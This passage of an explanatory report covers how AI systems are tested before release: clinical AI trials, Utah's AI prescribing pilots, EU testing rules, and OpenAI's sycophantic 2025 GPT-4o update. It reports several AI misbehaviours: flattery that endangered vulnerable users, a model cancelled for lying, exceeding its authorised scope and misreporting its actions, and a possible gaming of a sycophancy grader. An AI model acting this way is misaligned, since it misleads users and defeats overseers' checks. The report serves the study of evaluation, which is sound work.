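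The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure with AI Consult were 0.77 times the odds without it. The interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

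The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the control group, while another contributed 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are sicker, the raw rates can be misleading. Penda's earlier rollout split the clinicians within each clinic, which makes this problem less likely.

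The trial was also too small to detect a modest improvement. Agweyu's team had planned to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, and the trial had about 4,700 patients per group. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take about 10,800 per group by the formula used earlier for user studies, or 16,200 with the team's allowance for patients who share a clinician. The team's advisers estimated that detecting a modest difference in rare events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, would take more than 100,000 patients.

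Expert reviewers did find better diagnoses, treatment plans and notes in the AI group. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) accurately reports this finding in its headline, but it was a secondary outcome. Better decisions may improve patients' health, especially over more than 14 days, but most patients recover from minor illnesses whatever their clinician does. A buyer can conclude that a large short-term benefit is unlikely but a small one is still possible.

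Reviewers also examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Penda's early audit had found no unsafe advice in 99 cases, but a sample that small could not rule out a rate of up to 3%. The two samples also differ because the later one contained only red alerts from a newer version.

Clinicians followed the red-alert advice completely in only about 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%. Unlike the first rollout, this trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it is a better guide to ordinary use. The lack of incentives may also have reduced the effect.

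In the first study, Penda relied on a general form that lets it use patients' data for research, which an ethics committee judged sufficient. In the second, patients gave written consent before seeing the clinician and were told that an AI tool might be involved, but not which group they were in. An independent safety board reviewed the results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial. The team set no formal rule for stopping early if the tool proved effective, because it only advised clinicians. Staff also found and quickly corrected a configuration error that had given some control clinicians access to AI Consult. Any trial should check on the first day who actually has access.

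### Loosening supervision in stages

When a clinician makes each decision, as at Penda, they can catch bad advice before it harms anyone. Utah is testing how far a company can remove that protection. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), the state let Nolla Health's AI begin issuing first prescriptions for acne in October 2026, with prices starting at $4.99 a month. The pilot tests the service on paying customers before any wider release.

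The AI can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin, and only for adults without severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. In a second stage covering 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
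3. After that, a physician reviews a sample each week until the pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

Starting with approval in advance is sensible, because early mistakes take up the physician's time instead of harming a patient. But if none of 100 patients is given a dangerous prescription, that rules out only rates above about 3%. The same result in 500 patients would rule out rates above 0.6%. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases. If they disagree with 4% in the pilot, about 20 of the 500 patients in the second stage will receive a prescription that a physician would have changed. A day's delay in correcting most such mistakes is probably tolerable for mild acne creams, but might not be for heart medicine.

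A weekly sample can miss a fault for weeks. Suppose the AI writes 200 prescriptions a week, two are wrong, and the physician checks 20 at random. The chance of seeing at least one wrong prescription is 19% in any week and about 57% over four weeks. The physician could catch more errors by also checking every unusual case and every complaint.

ASCO AI in Oncology describes stages that depend on the number of patients but states no error rate that would delay the next stage. A safer rule would also require a low error rate. For example, the pilot could move to the second stage only if the physician had changed no more than two of the first 100 prescriptions, and return to the first if a serious mistake occurred later. The pilot also has no control group, so it can show whether physicians agree with the AI but not whether patients' skin improves more than it would have without the AI.

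In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from Doctronic recommends whether to renew existing prescriptions. Physicians supervised its work for the first five months and agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Those physicians were Doctronic's own and the sample was small, so the state has started an independent review. Utah also asks companies for their red-teaming test cases before they sign an agreement and for monthly data afterwards, according to Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*.

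State approval may not settle whether a pilot is legal. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, notes that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asks whether Nolla's AI is a medical device that needs review by the US Food and Drug Administration.

### European rules on real-world testing

The European Union's AI Act sets conditions for testing high-risk AI systems on people in real settings. These systems include many used in hiring, education and access to essential services. The rules would usually cover a trial of software that ranks job applicants, but not a trial like METR's of an ordinary programming assistant.

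Article 60 requires a testing plan that covers the aims, methods, places, participants, duration and monitoring. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60* explains that the company must submit the plan to the authority in the country where the test takes place and register the test. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law requires an explicit answer. This prevents long delays, but a test could begin without any official having examined the plan closely.

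Article 61 requires participants' freely given consent before they take part. They must first receive clear information about the test's nature, its aims and any inconvenience (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 61*), and about how long it is likely to last (Springlex, *Article 61*, 2024). A general research form like the one in Penda's first study would probably not be enough.

The EU changed these rules in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Article 60 originally covered only the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring. The amended *Article 60*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also covers AI in products regulated by the safety laws in Section A of Annex I. A new *Article 60a* lets individual countries allow tests of AI in products under Section B, which includes cars and aircraft, once they have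 adopted a framework for those tests.

The Omnibus also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products under Section A. Articles 60 and 61 are in a separate part of the Act, on innovation, so they appear to have applied since the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026.

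If so, until December 2027 the delay lets a company skip the trial and sell hiring software without facing the Act's main high-risk duties, while a company that wants to test the software on real applicants needs a plan, registration and consent. Before recruiting participants, a company running a trial should ask the national authority what the plan must contain, because Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60* leaves the details to separate rules from the European Commission.

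## Deciding on release when the tests disagree

Different kinds of test can give conflicting results. For example, benchmark scores may have risen and users in a live trial may like the new model, but experienced testers feel that something is wrong with it and can't say exactly what. OpenAI faced roughly this situation in April 2025. It launched the model, largely because of a favourable A/B test, and withdrew it within days.

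### How a small A/B test works

A small A/B test gives the new model to perhaps 1% of users, chosen at random. The developer should randomise by person, because if people got a different model with each message, nobody could tell which model made them come back the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company compares three kinds of data: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

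Even a small share of a large service's traffic gives precise results. Suppose users approve of 80% of 50,000 rated answers from the old model and 81% of 50,000 from the new one. If the ratings are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.25 points, so a one-point gain, which no individual tester could notice, is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The average can still hide serious harm to a few people. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report OpenAI's later estimate that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test with 100,000 users would include about 70 such people. If the new model harmed all of them and they all stopped approving of its answers, the overall rating would fall by less than a tenth of a point. It might even rise, because someone with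 a delusion may approve of answers that confirm it.

A developer also can't assume that people who use a model more are better off. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use ChatGPT more, so the study doesn't show that it caused these outcomes.

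### Why people approve of flattery

Sycophancy is excessive agreement and flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people chatted with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI and picked one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was picked by 54.6% of them, compared with about a third if they had no preference. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

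Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged their answers to factual questions, the version instructed to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the one without special instructions 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

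About 400 people then discussed policy or got feedback on emails from one of the four versions. They found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Their ratings of the strongly sycophantic version and the uninstructed one did not differ significantly. A developer that relied on satisfaction ratings would therefore have rejected the most accurate version, and could have missed the difference between a model that sometimes gives in and one that nearly always does.

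But people don't always prefer flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences and found that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, with many ties. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. So a developer can't correct for flattery by subtracting a fixed amount from every agreeable model's rating.

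Who rates the answers may also matter. The AI researcher John Schulman, quoted in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025), suspects that sycophancy arises when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. In an ordinary A/B test, the same person always does both. The developer can have other people judge a sample of the answers if users have agreed to share them.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

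OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model in April 2025, combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal (a score the model is trained to increase) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

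According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, engineers made many candidate versions and A/B tested the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. Users preferred the responses of the winning version, which the engineers called HH, and were more likely to return each day.

OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model at length, in what it calls "vibe checks". Members of its Model Behavior team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly.

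Accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but that some were more concerned about tone and style and some said the behaviour felt slightly off. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the testers had identified the fault, and OpenAI had less excuse for launching without a test for it.

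The launch and withdrawal took less than a week:

- **24–25 April:** OpenAI released the update to all users over two days. They soon complained of absurd praise. One asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.
- **27 April:** Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery.
- **28 April:** OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable.

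The rollback restored GG, a version from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The HH update can't explain the whole problem, because it was live for only a few days and Altman had already received worrying emails from users in March.

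### Why each test missed the fault

| Test | What OpenAI checked | Why it missed sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tests of training changes | Whether each change helped | The fault probably came from the combination |
| Offline evaluations, which use fixed prompts | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | None specifically tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus some high-stakes questions | Flattery can harm people who mean no harm |
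| A/B test | Approval and use | Flattery can increase both |
| Vibe checks | How the model behaves in conversation | Testers noticed something, but OpenAI gave the other results more weight |

The A/B test was also weak because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then used thumbs-up ratings to help judge it. If training taught the model to exploit a flaw in those ratings, that would also improve its A/B result.

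OpenAI had been slow to recognise how many people sought personal advice, so it also underestimated how much the fault mattered. Excessive praise does little harm to someone sharing a poem but can endanger someone who has decided to stop taking medication. The programmer Simon Willison told Fortune (2025) that people might base important decisions on advice meant only to make them feel good.

This could have been predicted. In 2020, when the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's technology, the policy researcher Gretchen Krueger tested how the model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The model sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Anthropic developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI's published rules for its models prohibited it.

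### How far a good A/B result answers a warning

Suppose that 5% of updates have a serious behavioural fault, and that expert testers flag 60% of the faulty updates and 15% of the sound ones (these figures are invented). Out of 1,000 updates, testers would flag 30 of the 50 faulty ones and about 143 of the 950 sound ones. A flagged update would therefore have about a 17% chance of being faulty (30 out of 173), compared with 5% for updates overall.

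The A/B test then comes back favourable, as it does for 80% of faulty updates and 90% of sound ones. That leaves 24 faulty updates and about 128 sound ones. The chance of a fault is now 24/152, or about 16%, so the favourable result has barely reduced it.

The general rule is that a result multiplies the odds of a fault by

P(result if faulty) / P(result if sound)

For the A/B test this ratio is 0.80/0.90, or 0.89, which is close to one, so a favourable result lowers the chance of a fault only slightly. Adding users to the test would not help if they provided the same kind of approval data. If flattery made faulty updates popular enough that 95% of them did well, a favourable result would instead raise the chance of a fault slightly, to about 18%.

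A test designed for the suspected fault is far more useful. Suppose 90% of faulty updates fail it, but only 5% of sound ones do. After the flag and the favourable A/B result, a pass would lower the chance of a fault from 16% to about 2%, roughly the same as for an update that testers never flagged. A failure would raise the chance to about 77%.

The developer can also use these figures to decide whether the test is worth the delay. It would catch a faulty update about once in every seven times that the developer ran it in this situation. If a faulty launch would cost more than about seven times as much as the delay, the developer should run it. (This leaves out the cost of sound updates that fail.)

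These calculations assume that test results are independent of each other among faulty updates and among sound ones. Under that assumption, if two testers with the same error rates separately flagged an update, the chance that it was faulty would rise from 5% to 46%.

### The case for trusting the numbers

Testers in the example raise nearly five false alarms for every fault they catch. If every alarm stopped a release, the developer would often withhold improvements without good reason. Lambert points out that models that seem odd are common and that it is hard to work out what is wrong with them. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check, most of which seemed good, and finds it impressive that such mistakes don't happen more often.

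Testers' impressions may also be a matter of taste. Those who helped shape the old model's tone may dislike any change to it. Users disagree about tone too. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. Lambert suggests that the April update might have been a better assistant for most conversations and unsuitable only for personal reflection and debate.

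The GPT-4o case is also famous because the testers were right. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its testers disliked a model that then caused no trouble. A developer should record how often this happens, because otherwise the 60% and 15% in the calculation are guesses.

These are good arguments against letting a vague objection block a release indefinitely, but much weaker arguments for ignoring it, because a team can test an objection without treating it as a veto. Someone who says a model "feels off" can save the conversations that gave them that impression. Colleagues can then compare the old and new models' answers to the same prompts without knowing which model wrote which. If the complaint is that the model praises bad ideas, they can give it 200 bad ideas and count how many it praises.

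Lambert quotes Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, who found that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right, because the company is measuring the wrong thing. "Usually" may be too strong for AI models, but when the two disagree, it is sensible to look first for what the data leave out.

### Rules to set in advance

It is easy to choose a limit that the model passes after seeing its results, especially when a launch date is close. The pharmacy chain could write these rules before testing an update to its chatbot (the limits are invented):

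| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
| What blocks release | One dangerous dose in testing, or the chatbot giving in to more than 2% of customers who wrongly dispute its advice |
| Who decides | The chief pharmacist, who has no target for sales or use and must give written reasons |
| What a warning triggers | The tester supplies examples, and colleagues get one week to build and run a test for the suspected fault |
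| How access widens | 1% of customers for three days, 5% for a week, 25% for a week, then everyone |
| What triggers rollback | One confirmed dangerous dose, or the chatbot giving in in 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen disputes |

If colleagues can't turn a warning into a test within a week, the chief pharmacist can extend the delay but has to set an end date and explain what would settle the matter. Once the chain has conversations to replay, it could also use a forecast rate from those replays as a limit.

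The person who decides whether to release a model should not have a stake in a measure that the model's fault might improve. At OpenAI, the executive who oversaw the April update also ran ChatGPT, where the rate of returning users had become an important measure of success. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) asks who authorised the launch and what threshold the update had to meet.

If the old chatbot gives in to 1% of customers who wrongly dispute its advice, a sample of 1,000 such disputes will contain about ten cases of it giving in. With a rollback limit of 20 cases, the chain would withdraw an equally good update only about 0.3% of the time, and would withdraw an update with a 3% rate about 98% of the time. The chain has to examine the conversations to count these cases, because customers who have just won an argument with the chatbot won't report it.

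Widening access slowly gives staff time to do this. OpenAI went from a small test to all its users in two days, then spent two more days monitoring the result. A slower release would have exposed fewer people to the model's sycophancy, but OpenAI would have had to check for it to be sure of noticing it during the early stages.

The chain also needs a safe version to return to. Before launch, it should run the old chatbot through any new test and rehearse switching back to it. Without that testing, it may restore a version with a milder form of the same fault, as OpenAI did.

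### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI admitted that launching the update had been the wrong call and promised several changes. The public evidence that it has carried them out is uneven:

| Promise | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds to block a launch, even if the A/B results are good | It cancelled one model over its behaviour |
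| Add an opt-in "alpha" test for some launches | It does not appear to have announced one |
| Give more weight to spot checks and interactive tests | Outsiders can't tell |
| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | It measured sycophancy in both for GPT-5 |
| Test more thoroughly whether models follow its behaviour rules | It added evaluations, including one for emotional reliance |
| Announce even subtle updates and explain known limitations | It announced at least one small update |

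The clearest improvement came with GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 for sycophancy on fixed prompts, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less among paying users. OpenAI got the A/B figures by grading a random sample of the answers, so an A/B test can detect sycophancy if the developer looks for it.

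However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the tests relied on a similar grader, GPT-5 could have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the grader recognises. OpenAI had made a similar mistake with thumbs-up ratings.

A further update in October 2025 dealt with conversations about mental health. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the company worked with more than 170 experts and achieved a 65% to 80% reduction in responses that fell short of its standards. As an example of openness about smaller changes, The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) reports that Altman described a February update to GPT-5.2 Instant as "not a huge change".

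The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence that a model's behaviour can now block its launch. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI abandoned the release planned for October, although it expected the model to be much better at working without human help. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*, OpenAI's Saachi Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other whether it reported its actions.

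OpenAI deserves credit for giving up a more capable model, but it had measured evidence of those faults. In 2025 it had promised to block launches on qualitative evidence too, and the cancellation doesn't show whether it would keep that promise. When it released GPT-6.2 in November, Altman conceded that the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with". *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the feedback on Astra as mostly negative. Releasing it may have been reasonable, since an awkward model is less dangerous than a flattering one, but complaints about personality evidently did not stop the launch.

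Independent checks matter because OpenAI wrote most of this evidence itself. Steven Adler, who once led its tests for dangerous capabilities, argued in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025) that the company had not run the right tests. He also asked what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one. The update could have passed a poor test, which would have made the launch look safer. In July 2025, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had not arranged independent verification of its fixes.

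Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media have since compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. They found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. The MIT group found a significant improvement in simulated crises but weaker responses to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

Sycophancy has not disappeared from OpenAI's later models. On one benchmark in Naveed and Fain's study, GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time without special instructions and 54.8% of the time when told to put accuracy first. A simple instruction can therefore reduce sycophancy considerably, though with some loss of user satisfaction. These figures don't show whether OpenAI's models have improved, because GPT-5.4-mini is a small model and the study did not include GPT-4o.

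OpenAI still has a commercial reason to favor models that users like. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a list of goals that included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year.
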